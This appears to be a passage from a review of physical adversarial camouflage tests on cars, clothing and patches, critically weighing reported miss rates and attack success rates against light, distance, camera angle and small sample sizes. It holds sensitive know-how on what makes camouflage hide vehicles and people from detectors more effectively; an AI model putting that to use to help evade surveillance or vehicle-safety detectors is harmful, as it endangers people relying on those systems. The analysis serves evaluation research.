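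Even the 13 points for YOLOv5 may not all come from the computed pattern. A random pattern can also change detection rates, and the team did not wrap the car in one for comparison. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran that control on a 1:20 model car in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*. A random texture lowered the share of frames in which YOLOv3 detected the model from 62.5% to 44.3%, raised SSD's share from 84.1% to 95.5%, and left Faster R-CNN's unchanged at 81.8%.

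Cai and colleagues also tested random noise in their simulation, where it lowered YOLOv5's precision from 75.4% to 62.5%. On the Peugeot, the computed texture lowered YOLOv5's precision only from 98.83% to 93.44%. Simulated and real scores are hard to compare, but the Peugeot results don't rule out that a random wrap would have done as well.

### Evening and drone photographs

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the camouflaged car between late afternoon and twilight. They conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera can no longer capture its fine detail and the detector relies on the car's outline, wheels and windows instead. The table gives the miss rates as percentages.

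| Detector | Plain, daytime | Camouflaged, daytime | Camouflaged, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87 | 17.00 | 7.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60 | 10.40 | 0.5 |
| SSD | 14.10 | 12.70 | 0 |

The first column casts doubt on that conclusion. Faster R-CNN and SSD detected the camouflaged car in the evening far more reliably than they had detected the plain car by day. If the texture had only lost its effect, the camouflaged car would have been at most as easy to detect as the plain one. Something else about the evening photographs must have helped these two detectors, perhaps the distance, the background or the choice of viewpoints, and it could have helped YOLOv5 as well. The paper reports no photographs of the plain Peugeot on a similar evening, which would have settled the question.

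The paper also describes Faster R-CNN's precision as better in the evening, but its tables give an AP of 92.00% for the day and a precision of 87.7% for the evening, and these measures aren't comparable.

The team took 26 photographs from above with a small drone. YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and YOLOv9 and DETR a cell phone. Di and colleagues see this as a vulnerability shared by very different detectors. They argue that the roof carries the full texture and that the wheels and grille, which usually help a detector, are hidden from above.

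They report example labels but no miss rate, and they don't show a plain car seen from the drone for comparison. This matters because Liu and colleagues, in their work on the 1:20 model, found the same error in rendered pictures that apparently show ordinary cars. A detector used in earlier camouflage studies labelled the car a "cell phone" from above with a confidence of at least 0.9, and its accuracy dropped quickly once the camera was more than 45 degrees above the horizontal. Such views are rare in training data, so a plain Peugeot might well have been labelled a phone too.

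### The same texture in simulation, on a model and on the car

Di and colleagues compare results for the Peugeot with those from a simulation and from a model car in a laboratory. Each cell of the table gives the percentage miss rate for the plain car, then for the camouflaged one, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Detector | Simulation | Model car | Peugeot |
|---|---|---|---|
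| YOLOv5 | 28.78 → 59.50 (+30.72) | 31.56 → 19.84 (−11.72) | 3.87 → 17.00 (+13.13) |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20 → 63.20 (+34.00) | 39.66 → 47.29 (+7.63) | 4.66 → 10.50 (+5.84) |
| RT-DETR | 13.09 → 63.27 (+50.18) | 32.78 → 62.78 (+30.00) | 0.00 → 2.50 (+2.50) |

The rise was smaller on the Peugeot than in simulation, by 57% for YOLOv5, 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR. The paper rounds the YOLOv5 figure, the most favourable of the three, to 60%.

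The size of the gap also depends on the arithmetic. In simulation the texture doubled YOLOv5's miss rate, and on the Peugeot it more than quadrupled it, so a ratio would make the texture look stronger outdoors. That is misleading, because a small starting value inflates the ratio. A fairer measure is the net share of otherwise detectable cars that the texture hid. If $m_0$ is the miss rate for the plain car and $m_1$ the rate for the camouflaged one, this share is

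$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

For YOLOv5, it fell from 43% in simulation to 14% on the Peugeot, a drop of about two-thirds. For RT-DETR, it fell from 58% to 2.5%.

The order of the detectors also reversed. RT-DETR was the most vulnerable of the three in simulation and the least vulnerable on the Peugeot, while the reverse was true of YOLOv5. Di and colleagues attribute RT-DETR's strong result on the car to its transformer design, which they say relies on the whole object more than on local texture. But RT-DETR has the same design in simulation, where its miss rate rose by 50 points, so this explanation could hold only for real photographs. The same objection applies to their suggestion that training on COCO's large and varied set of photographs makes detectors robust, unless this robustness doesn't extend to rendered images.

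Besides the high miss rates for plain cars in simulation, one other result in the table looks odd. YOLOv5 missed the model car less often when it was camouflaged than when it was plain. Its precision also dropped from 97.40% to 45.13% with the camouflage, which means it drew about 12 false boxes for every 10 correct ones. It may have found the car more often only because it drew so many boxes. The two miss rates may also have been swapped by mistake when the table was typed up, since AP fell too.

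YOLOv5's results don't fit the paper's description of an attack that weakens steadily from simulation to model car to full-size car. On the model car, the attack had no measured effect on YOLOv5's miss rate, but it lowered precision by 52 points, compared with 26 in simulation.

RT-DETR's results are more consistent, and they narrow down where the texture became less effective. The printed texture still raised the miss rate by 30 points on the scale model, so printing and photographing it did not destroy most of its effect. Most of what remained disappeared between the laboratory and the Peugeot test, for which the team adapted the pattern to another car, enlarged it and moved outdoors. The real car was also much easier to recognise. RT-DETR missed the plain scale model a third of the time but never missed the plain Peugeot, so the texture had to lower the detector's confidence much further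 to hide the real car.

### Was it the first full-size test?

Di and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one had previously measured how well a full-coverage adversarial texture works on a real vehicle. They say earlier real-vehicle tests used stickers or strips, and cite as one example *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), which puts one or two patterns on each chosen area of a car to change how it looks to an infrared camera.

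*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) introduced a method called UPC and tested it on two full-size cars, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. The team took 120 photographs in five places, from 8 to 12 metres away and over an arc of 90 degrees. The plain cars were always detected correctly, but the camouflaged cars were detected correctly in only 29 of the 120 photographs (24%) and in 120 of 453 frames (26%) of video taken from the same angles.

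UPC kept its patterns off the windows, lights and tyres, as full-coverage textures do. However, Liu and colleagues describe the patterns as two-dimensional patches, so they probably covered only part of the bodywork. If so, the Peugeot could be the first car with a full-coverage texture in a published quantitative test, though it wasn't the first full-size car in one. Even its texture didn't cover all the bodywork, since the paper lists the bumpers among the unmodified parts.

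The UPC result is much stronger than the Peugeot's, perhaps partly because the UPC test covered only a narrow arc of views. When Liu's team put UPC patterns on their model car and filmed it through a full turn, Faster R-CNN still detected it in 70.5% of frames, compared with 81.8% for the plain model. This is only weak evidence that UPC fails from other angles, because Liu's team was testing a rival method and used a different car.

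Liu's own method, PAV-Camou, is meant to produce textures for real vehicles, but its physical test used only the 1:20 model, a 3D-printed Chevrolet Impala on a turntable. In that test, it cut Faster R-CNN's detection rate from 81.8% to 9.1%.

### The Audi

In the other full-size test of 2026, Lyu and colleagues introduced BEVCA, a texture that targets detectors like BEVFormer-base, which place 3D boxes on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map made from six cameras. For each simulated scene, they compared the maps BEVFormer-base produced with and without the target car, then adjusted the texture to make the two maps more alike around the car's position.

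The outdoor test included a second texture, CNCA, which Lyu and colleagues had made in 2024 to fool YOLOv3 and tested on a 1:12 model. The team stuck each texture onto a full-size Audi in turn and collected 150 samples of the car with each texture and 150 with normal paint. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 30.00 | 49.60 |
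| BEVFormer-small | 29.49 | 46.99 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.80 | 64.41 |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 34.99 | 42.13 |

BEVCA beat CNCA on every detector, by 7 to 22 points. This is the test's most useful result, because both textures were conspicuous and the same cameras recorded them on the same car, so the oddity of a wrapped car can't explain the difference. That oddity could explain part of CNCA's own 29% to 43%, though, because the team did not test a random pattern either.

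In simulation, CNCA lowered BEVFormer-base's AP only from 0.618 to 0.567, a loss of 8%, but on the street its ASR against the same detector was 30%. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. For AP, a box is correct here when its centre is close enough to the car's true position on the ground. ASR is the share of cars found in normal paint that the detector no longer finds under camouflage. As with YOLOv5 on the Peugeot, the loss of detections can be much larger than the loss of AP.

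The ASR also has a stricter rule about position, an IoU of at least 0.5. If the team measured this overlap on the ground, a box of the right size fails once it slides by more than a third of the car's length or width:

$$\frac{L-d}{L+d} = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{L}{3}$$

For a car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, that is an error of 1.6 metres lengthways or 0.6 metres sideways. Judging distance from camera images alone is difficult, so in some of the attacks counted as successes, the detector may have found the car but put it in slightly the wrong place. The paper's simulated examples include cars the detector missed and cars it misplaced.

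A texture that has no effect can still have an ASR above zero. Suppose a detector finds a plain car in 80 of 100 positions and misses the other 20 because of passing shadows or reflections. If the team photographs the plain car again on another day, the detector will probably miss about 16 of the original 80, which gives an ASR of 20% without any texture. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often the detectors found the plain Audi, so the size of this effect is unknown.

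The team must have counted more than one detection per sample or averaged several rates to get 42.80%, because no fraction with a denominator of 150 or less rounds to that figure.

### What fine-tuning did to the simulated scores

The simulated test differed from the street test in the detectors as well as the measure. BEVFormer was trained on real driving scenes from nuScenes and did poorly on images from CARLA, so Lyu and colleagues trained each detector on 500 simulated samples before scoring it. They also published the results without this step. The table gives the AP for each texture and, in brackets, the share of the plain car's AP that the texture removed.

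| Detector | Plain | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base, fine-tuned | 0.618 | 0.567 (8%) | 0.191 (69%) |
| BEVFormer-base, original | 0.309 | 0.227 (27%) | 0.080 (74%) |
| BEVFormer-small, fine-tuned | 0.721 | 0.626 (13%) | 0.285 (60%) |
| BEVFormer-small, original | 0.324 | 0.253 (22%) | 0.126 (61%) |

Fine-tuning doubled BEVFormer-base's AP on the plain car and made CNCA look much weaker. The street test presumably used the original detectors, since the purpose of the extra training was to adapt them to simulated images. Against the original BEVFormer-base, CNCA removed 27% of the AP, so its 30% on the street is less of a surprise. (The two percentages still measure different things, and their closeness is partly luck.)

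BEVCA's advantage over CNCA was smaller outdoors than in simulation, whether the simulated tests used the fine-tuned BEVFormer-base or the original. In simulation, BEVCA removed about eight times as much of the fine-tuned model's AP as CNCA did, and nearly three times as much of the original's. On the street, it hid only 1.7 times as many cars. Training on a small dataset can also make camouflage less effective. When Lyu and colleagues trained BEVFormer-base on 500 samples of their own camouflage, its AP on the camouflaged car recovered from 0.191 to 0.615.

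The simulated effect also varied greatly with the car's position. Across 24 combinations of distance and direction, with 40 samples of each, the AP under BEVCA ranged from 0.001 at 40 metres to 0.641 at 15 metres, both from the same direction. The paper doesn't give the plain car's AP for each position, so some values may be low only because the detector does badly at those positions anyway. But with this much variation, testing from other positions on the street could have produced a noticeably different ASR. The paper says only that the outdoor positions covered different distances and angles.

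### Why the two cars gave such different results

| | Peugeot | Audi |
|---|---|---|
| Car for which the team computed the texture | A different model | Audi e-tron |
| Detectors | Six that draw 2D boxes on single images | Four that place 3D boxes using six cameras |
| Target detector included outdoors | No | Yes, with three others |
| Comparison | Plain car, about a week apart | Plain car and a rival texture |
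| Measure | Miss rate | Share of previously found cars that the detector then missed |
| Result | −3.20 to +13.13 points | 42.13% to 64.41% |

The different ways of counting misses explain little of the contrast. YOLOv5 found the plain Peugeot in 96.13% of cases and missed the camouflaged one in 17.00%. Under the Audi team's definition, the Peugeot's ASR would therefore be between 13.7%, if YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car in every view where it had missed the plain one, and 17.7% (17.00 / 96.13), if the two sets of misses did not overlap. Both figures are well below the lowest for BEVCA, and even below CNCA's. The stricter test of position for 3D boxes could still explain part of the difference, but the published figures are not enough to estimate how much.

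The Peugeot test didn't include YOLOv3, the detector its texture was made for, but that isn't a sufficient explanation either. CNCA was also made for YOLOv3, and it still had an ASR of at least 29% when it was tested on the Audi against four detectors of an entirely different kind. BEVCA did better against BEVDet-R50, which the team had not used to compute it, than against BEVFormer-base, which the team had used.

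The change of car is a more plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues report in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that a texture designed for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus, apparently in simulation. Suryanto's team also found that ACTIVE lost only a little effectiveness on other simulated cars. But Lyu and colleagues state that a texture is tied to its vehicle's shape and must be optimised again for a different class of vehicle.

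A simulated transfer leaves out the physical distortions, which may be what weakens the camouflage. In the PAV-Camou test, Liu and colleagues printed one version of their texture without first correcting the UV map, which left distortions they describe as hard to see with the naked eye. YOLOv3 found the model car in 79.5% of frames with this version, 1.1% with the corrected version and 62.5% with no camouflage, so the distorted texture gave no protection against that detector. The percentages all fit a count of 88 frames of a single model, which is a small sample, but the difference between the two versions is very large. The Peugeot's texture was stretched and cropped far more visibly.

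Neither full-size study tested the same texture on both the car it was designed for and a different car, which would isolate this factor. Even the Audi may not be a perfect match, because the paper describes it only as "a full-size Audi" and doesn't name the model.

The difference in the kind of detector remains the hardest to assess, though it would also take the least work to investigate, because no one would have to wrap another vehicle. Lyu and colleagues could run YOLOv3 on the individual camera images of the Audi in its CNCA texture. That would show how well an ordinary 2D detector performs against a texture computed to fool it, on a real car of the make the texture was designed for.

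## How do light, distance and viewing angle change the result?

In the physical tests that varied distance, patterns usually became less effective as the camera moved away. In simulation, camera height made more difference than distance or direction. The evidence on light is less consistent. Some textures lose part of their effect in the dark, while others seem to become more effective.

### Changing one condition at a time

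To measure the effect of light, a tester can photograph the same car from the same positions under several kinds of light and report a score for each. This is called a sweep, in which one condition changes and the others stay fixed. Each step also needs control photos of the car without camouflage, because detectors may recognise any car less reliably in the dark.

Covering every combination of several conditions takes many photographs. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, tested two versions of RAUCA, a camouflage trained on simulated weather, and four rival textures on 1:12 models of an Audi e-tron. They took 4,032 photographs of seven models, including a plain one, which makes 576 each. That total fits two distances, 24 azimuths, four elevations and three kinds of light:

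$$2 \times 24 \times 4 \times 3 = 576$$

The paper's wording, "eight azimuths per 15°", is hard to interpret. Steps of 15 degrees around a full circle give 24 azimuths, but eight azimuths would also give 576 photographs if the team used all three kinds of light at each of its three locations (2 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 3). If there were 24 azimuths, each kind of light had its own location, so the background changed along with the light. If there were eight azimuths 15 degrees apart, the photographs covered an arc of only 105 degrees.

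The paper also gives puzzling distances of 5 and 10 cm. A phone camera with an 80-degree field of view captures only about 8 cm of an object 5 cm away, and the model car is about 40 cm long. The figures may be distances from a full-size car, in metres rather than centimetres. The team's simulations included distances of 5 and 10 metres, which correspond to 42 and 83 cm from the model.

The newer RAUCA texture lowered AP@0.5 from 92.4% to 44.8% on average across six detectors, while ACTIVE lowered it to 49.7%. The paper reports only combined figures for sunlight, shadow and darkness, so they don't show how light changed the result.

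Even with careful planning, people stand differently from one photograph to the next, and testers attach patches in slightly different places. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by showing patches on a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard figures. They could then change the patch's position, size or rotation without changing the figure's pose. But a screen produces its own light, so this method can't show how ink looks in sun or shade.

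### Noon, night and fog

An earlier test of RAUCA does give results by condition. For *RAUCA* (2024), Zhou, Lyu and colleagues photographed six 1:12 scale models at noon, in the afternoon and at night, on an asphalt road and in an open square. They took 144 photographs of each model at each time of day, and another 120 of each in fog from a smoke machine. The table gives YOLOv3's AP@0.5 in per cent, with the drop from the plain model in brackets.

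| Texture | Noon | Afternoon | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 82.0 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| DAS | 77.8 (3.2) | 78.1 (3.9) | 67.0 (5.8) | 79.3 (−7.2) |
| FCA | 48.8 (32.2) | 54.7 (27.3) | 46.2 (26.6) | 47.3 (24.8) |
| DTA | 38.2 (42.8) | 43.8 (38.2) | 37.9 (34.9) | 15.8 (56.3) |
| ACTIVE | 25.3 (55.7) | 26.4 (55.6) | 24.2 (48.6) | 16.3 (55.8) |
| RAUCA | 25.2 (55.8) | 19.1 (62.9) | 13.7 (59.1) | 20.0 (52.1) |

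A sweep needs a control at every step because the plain model's AP can change too. The drop in AP caused by ACTIVE shrank from 55.7 points at noon to 48.6 at night, because the plain model's AP fell by about 8 points while ACTIVE's fell only slightly. Without the plain model for comparison, ACTIVE's lower AP at night would have looked like a stronger attack. RAUCA's drop grew by about 3 points from noon to night. With 144 photographs in each group, chance alone could move a score by about 7 points, so neither change is firm evidence that the attack's effect differs between noon and night.

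*RAUCA* reports that its texture works well at night. But in a competitor's model-car test, described in *R-PGA*, the newer version, RAUCA-E2E, lost more of its effect in low light than ACTIVE did.

The fog results are harder to interpret because the team photographed the models on an imitation road on a desktop, so the background changed as well as the air. The team took five consecutive pictures from each position to even out the drifting smoke, but there were only 24 positions. YOLOv3 did 7 points better at detecting the DAS model than the plain one, although the DAS texture was supposed to hide it. DTA worked far better in fog than in clear air, even though fog should make its pattern fainter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't keep the fog's density constant. Some of these results could be due to the fog being thicker for some models than for others.

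The two RAUCA tests also show how much results can change when a team repeats a test. Both used the same make of phone, a model Audi of the same scale, and the published ACTIVE and DTA textures. Averaged over the three times of day, ACTIVE lowered YOLOv3's AP by 53 points and DTA by 39 in the earlier test. In the later test, the drops were 44 and 27 points. The positions and lighting differed between the tests, but the papers don't give enough detail to separate their effects.

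### How light alters a pattern

A simple formula shows how light affects the value that a camera records for one element of a pattern:

$$I = k(\rho E + G) + n$$

Here $E$ is the light falling on the element, $\rho$ is the share that the print reflects, $G$ is glare from the surface, $k$ is the camera's exposure setting and $n$ is noise. Suppose two neighbouring elements reflect 60% and 20% of the light. Without glare or noise, the first is three times as bright as the second. If the surface adds glare equal to 40% of the incoming light, the values become 100% and 60%. The ratio falls to 1.67, so the pattern loses much of its contrast.

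Shadow lowers $E$, which by itself leaves the ratio at three to one. But a camera normally uses one exposure for the whole picture. If the two elements have values of 60 and 20 in sunlight, on a scale that ends at 100, they have values of 6 and 2 in a shadow that receives a tenth of the light. The edge of the shadow then creates a jump from 60 to 6, larger than any in the pattern itself. If overexposure doubled the sunlit values, they would be 120 and 40, but the camera can't record anything above 100, so the recorded difference would be 60 instead of 80.

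Noise matters most in dim light. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly by roughly the square root of the count. Suppose two parts of a pattern send 2,500 and 2,000 photons to their respective pixels by day. The difference of 500 is about ten times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 25 and 20, and the difference of 5 is no larger than the noise. Cameras often compensate by exposing for longer or averaging neighbouring pixels, but both can blur small details, so strong contrasts between large areas remain visible longest as the light fades.

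Training on simulated weather can make a texture more effective under some of these changes, but only if the renderer shows them on the car. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared training in one kind of weather with training in 16. With their own renderer, training in 16 kinds lowered YOLOv3's AP from 42% to 30%. With the simpler renderer that FCA used, it raised AP from 60% to 64%, making the attack slightly weaker. The team suggests that the simpler renderer could not show the weather's effects on the car, so the car clashed more with its background.

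The 16 conditions were also less varied than they seem. They combined four levels of fog with four heights of the sun, but two of those heights were below the horizon. According to the later paper, CARLA is dark whenever the sun is below the horizon, so half of the conditions were night scenes that differed mainly in fog.

### Bright light and dusk

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, varied the light in a physical test of patches that hide people. They used 30 kinds of patch, five levels of light, distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and angles from −90 to 90 degrees, and captured 540 frames with an iPhone. The attacks became weaker as the light increased. The attack on the Peugeot, by contrast, seemed to weaken as the light faded, since YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car less often in the evening photographs than in the daytime ones.

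Both findings could be true if the tests covered different ranges of light. Zheng and colleagues number their light levels from 1 to 5 without giving them in lux, the standard unit. A bright office has about 500 lux, similar to outdoors around sunset, while direct sunlight can reach 100,000. If the team worked indoors, its brightest level may have been no brighter than the start of the Peugeot's evening session. A pattern could also work best in moderate light if glare weakens it in brighter light and image noise weakens it in dimmer light.

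The objects also differed. A flat patch on a person may reflect light across its whole surface at once, whereas a car's curved panels usually reflect it only in places. Extra daylight would also interfere less with the Peugeot's matte film than with a shinier print.

However, neither result shows clearly that light changed the attack itself. The Peugeot test had no plain car in the evening for comparison. Zheng and colleagues show their results by light level only in a chart, and their description of the test gives no scores for people without patches. People may be easier to detect in brighter light, with or without a patch. The 540 frames also average only 18 for each kind of patch, so the team can't have photographed every patch in every combination of light, distance and angle.

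### Distance and the number of pixels

As the camera moves away, each element of a pattern covers fewer pixels. For an element of width $w$ facing a camera at distance $D$, the number of pixels across it is about

$$N = \frac{fw}{D}$$

where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an element 5 cm wide covers 0.05 × 1,000 / 10 = 5 pixels at 10 metres and 1.25 pixels at 40 metres.

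Each pixel records the average colour of the area it covers, so a pixel on a border mixes the colours on either side. In a row of elements that are each $N$ pixels wide, the share of pixels that lie entirely within one element is $(N-1)/N$, which is 80% at 10 metres and 20% at 40 metres. For a pattern of squares, which has borders in both directions, the shares are 64% and 4%. At 40 metres, almost every pixel is therefore a mixture, and a red and green pattern begins to look brown.

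The software can mix the colours further by shrinking the picture before running the detector. If it reduces a picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the element covers 1.7 pixels at 10 metres and 0.4 at 40 metres. Bagley and colleagues argue that researchers have paid little attention to this loss of detail. Their patches use larger areas of a single colour, which keep their structure better when the image shrinks.

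In the patch study by Zheng and colleagues, the detector's AP for people with patches rose, as expected, from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres. People look smaller from farther away, which should make them harder to detect, so the rise probably came from the patches losing their effect.

A texture on a car can be less sensitive to distance than one on clothing. In simulation, Suryanto and colleagues found that ACTIVE's effect was fairly stable between 5 and 15 metres. A car has more room for the pattern than a person's chest. During optimisation, the team also shrank the images at random, to as little as a quarter of their size, to imitate a camera up to four times as far away.

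### Patches in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested patches from much farther away. They attached patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route. They then drove the Jeep around a property in the Mojave desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). Bright sun caused glare, the Jeep raised dust, and trees sometimes hid the Jeep. The team ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage, one with standard COCO training and three trained further on overhead images.

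These patches were meant to create false detections on themselves and hide other objects nearby, so they were not camouflage in the usual sense. They worked well in digital tests. On one set of aerial images, the larger patch cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.27. But in 22 desert videos, the team found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

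Hartnett and colleagues checked whether the patches were faulty. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced false detections, but a photograph of a blank white wall did not. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked. The prints and the desert scenery were therefore not enough to explain the failure, and the team suspects that the main cause was the change in scale.

The pixel formula supports this explanation. The largest printed patches were 4 feet wide. Such a patch would be about 10 pixels wide in video filmed from 400 feet by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The smaller of the two designs was 160 pixels wide, so each pixel in the video would have averaged about 16 columns of the pattern. The patch would have to be within 25 feet of the camera to fill 160 pixels. The paper doesn't give the drone's focal length, but a typical wide lens would lead to a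 similar conclusion. In a digital example, the patch lost its effect when the team shrank it to 89.5% of its size, a far smaller change than the one in the desert.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that physical attacks on overhead detectors are much harder than earlier work suggested. Their evidence supports this more strongly for their own patches than for adversarial patterns in general. They trained only one of their patches on images at different scales, between half and double the original size, and saw no clear improvement. But at half size, a 160-pixel design would still be 80 pixels wide, eight times as wide as in the example. They also judged the physical results by looking at frames and did not report a success rate.

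### Camera height and direction

Turning a surface away from the camera has a similar effect to moving it farther away, but in one direction only. At an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the width of an element becomes

$$N = \frac{fw\cos\theta}{D}$$

Viewed 60 degrees from head-on, the 5 cm element at 10 metres is 2.5 pixels wide instead of 5, but its height stays the same. Turning a car also brings other panels into view, so the detector gets a different part of the pattern.

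Suryanto and colleagues varied the camera's distance, direction and elevation (which they call pitch) in simulation. They used four distance bands from 5 to 15 metres, three elevation bands from 0 to 45 degrees and 12 directions around the car, and averaged the results over four detectors. They found that elevation affected the attacks' performance the most.

The texture's training may explain part of this result. All the training pictures came from 5 metres away at a pitch of 15 degrees, but from 12 directions around the car. The random shrinking added something like a range of distances, but nothing comparable varied the pitch. A texture trained at several camera heights might therefore depend less on pitch.

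Pitch also changes how much of the bare windows and wheels is visible to the camera. Detectors can mislabel even plain cars from above, so a low score from a steep angle doesn't prove that the camouflage works.

An average over viewing angles can obscure the views in which an attack fails. Suppose a team photographs a car from 24 azimuths and a texture hides it in 19 of them, for an average success rate of 79%. If the five failures are the views within 30 degrees of the front of the car, the texture would fail against the camera of an oncoming vehicle. Clothing has the same problem, since the AdvTexture T-shirt worked much better from the front and back than from the side.

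In Liang and colleagues' simulated test of ACTIVE, for example, YOLOv3's AP was about 65% from level with the car and zero from 45 degrees above. Averaging the two gives about 33%, which describes neither view. The attack would look very strong to a drone operator and much weaker to a driver.

The choice of views also affects RAUCA's physical scores. In the later test, Zhou and colleagues used elevations of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, so if they took the same number of pictures at each, three-quarters came from 30 degrees or higher. A camera 1.5 metres above the road, aimed at the middle of a car 12 metres away, points down by only about 3 degrees. The level photographs are therefore the closest to what another car's camera would record, but neither RAUCA paper gives a separate physical score for them.

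## Why do outdoor tests rest on so few people, cars and scenes?

Outdoor tests of adversarial clothing rarely involve more than eight wearers, and each of the two full-size car tests of 2026 used only one car. Wrapping a car takes time and money, and researchers can't repeat the same weather. These obstacles are less of a reason for the small size of clothing tests, which also depends on how researchers recruit people and get published.

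### Seven early papers

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the physical tests in seven papers on things people wear or carry to fool computer vision: two caps, two T-shirts, two kinds of glasses and a patch. Some were meant to evade person detectors and others to fool face recognition. Six of the papers had 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 test subjects, and the number for the seventh, on the patch by Thys and colleagues, was unknown. Four of the seven gave no information about the subjects' age, gender or race.

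When it was unclear who had taken part, the reviewers asked the papers' authors and learned that researchers had often tested the designs on themselves, friends or colleagues. Such people are easy to recruit, but they are often similar in age and build. The clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height and weight, or how they wore the clothes.

None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or ethics approval. Albert and colleagues argue that machine learning research often escapes ethics review because it uses existing public datasets, so no one outside the research team questions how it tests on people. But review doesn't necessarily lead to larger samples. The only paper that discussed possible harm was about a cap that shines infrared light at the wearer's face, and it gave the medical risk as its reason for recruiting few volunteers.

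The review also cites incentives as a cause. Researchers under pressure to publish gain little from repeating a successful demonstration on 30 more people, and they may be unable to publish an attack that failed. The desert test by Hartnett and colleagues, in which no printed patch worked as intended, is one of the few published failures.

Albert and colleagues recommend that researchers stop testing on a single participant. They want participants to vary in gender, race, height, weight, body shape and physical ability, and to include people from heavily surveilled groups in particular. They also want tests to cover several environments and viewing angles, papers to describe methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and publishers to make authors state the limits of their trials prominently. Albert and colleagues had a practical reason for concern, since activists had approached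 several of them about using such designs in dangerous situations.

The review's seven papers may not represent the field, because it focused particularly on papers with wide press coverage. According to the review, the tests were too small to show whether the designs work better on some people than on others. Later work suggests that the difference could be large. For example, the clothing by Yan and colleagues worked much less well in simulation without training on people of several sizes.

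### Has practice changed?

Three recent clothing papers report ethics approval and describe their tests in more detail. The first is Zhang and colleagues' study of defended detectors. The second, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), combined printed cloth with aluminium film to fool systems that use both an ordinary and a thermal camera. The third, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), tested a coat with hidden insulating patches that form a pattern visible only to a thermal camera.

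| Study | Wearers | Images in the main physical test | Other clothes or patches tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Probably 128 per outfit | Other adversarial outfits |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 | 5,220 pairs from 116 videos | Ordinary clothes, random pattern, handheld patch |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | 8 | 6,000 from 100 videos | Ordinary clothes, random pattern |

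The number of images has grown much more than the number of people. The three studies used two to eight wearers, about the same range as in the 2020 review. Zhang's two actors were both young and tall, and the main texts of the other two papers don't describe the volunteers' ages or builds. All three studies have links to Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the ethics approvals may reflect one institution's rules more than a change across the field.

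Papers still vary in how fully they report their outdoor tests. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its camouflage clothing evaded detection more than 90% of the time from most angles. Its main text doesn't say how many people wore the clothes, where the team filmed or how many frames it scored.

### Money, labour and weather

The cost of materials doesn't explain why clothing tests are so small. The thermal coat needs 36 patches of aerogel (a light insulating material), each 6 cm square. The team bought a 1.5 by 1.5 metre sheet, enough for 17 coats. Zhu and colleagues describe fabric and aluminium film as cheap, though they give no prices.

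Labour is a bigger obstacle. A tailor has to sew each printed outfit, and someone has to recruit and film the volunteers. The thermal team also marked the people in all 6,000 images by hand, which a simulator does automatically.

Cars are more expensive to test because each new texture needs a new wrap. Once Lyu and colleagues had computed their texture, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, they could render it in any number of simulated scenes. They compared seven adversarial designs in simulation but printed only two for the Audi. A lack of materials can also limit physical tests. Zhu and colleagues left out two rival designs because they didn't have materials such as the heat-reflecting film used in one of those designs.

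Changing the Peugeot's surface took about a week, but a person can change clothes in minutes, so the thermal team could film the same volunteers at the same spot in ordinary, random-pattern and adversarial coats.

Weather also makes results hard to repeat. The thermal coat had an ASR of 78.08% in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog, with 1,200 images for each condition. The paper doesn't report how many days these images cover. If all the fog pictures came from one morning, anything else unusual about that morning would look like an effect of fog. Temperature could have such an effect, because according to the paper, above about 30 °C the patches become nearly as warm as the wearer and the pattern fades.

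### Why many frames are not many tests

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If a team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Audi test found an ASR of 49.6% for BEVFormer-base, with 150 samples of the car in each condition. If these were 150 independent trials, the margin would be $1.96\sqrt{0.496 \times 0.504 / 150} = 0.08$, or 8 percentage points either way. (The true margin would be slightly wider, because the ASR leaves out samples in which the detector missed the car in normal paint.)

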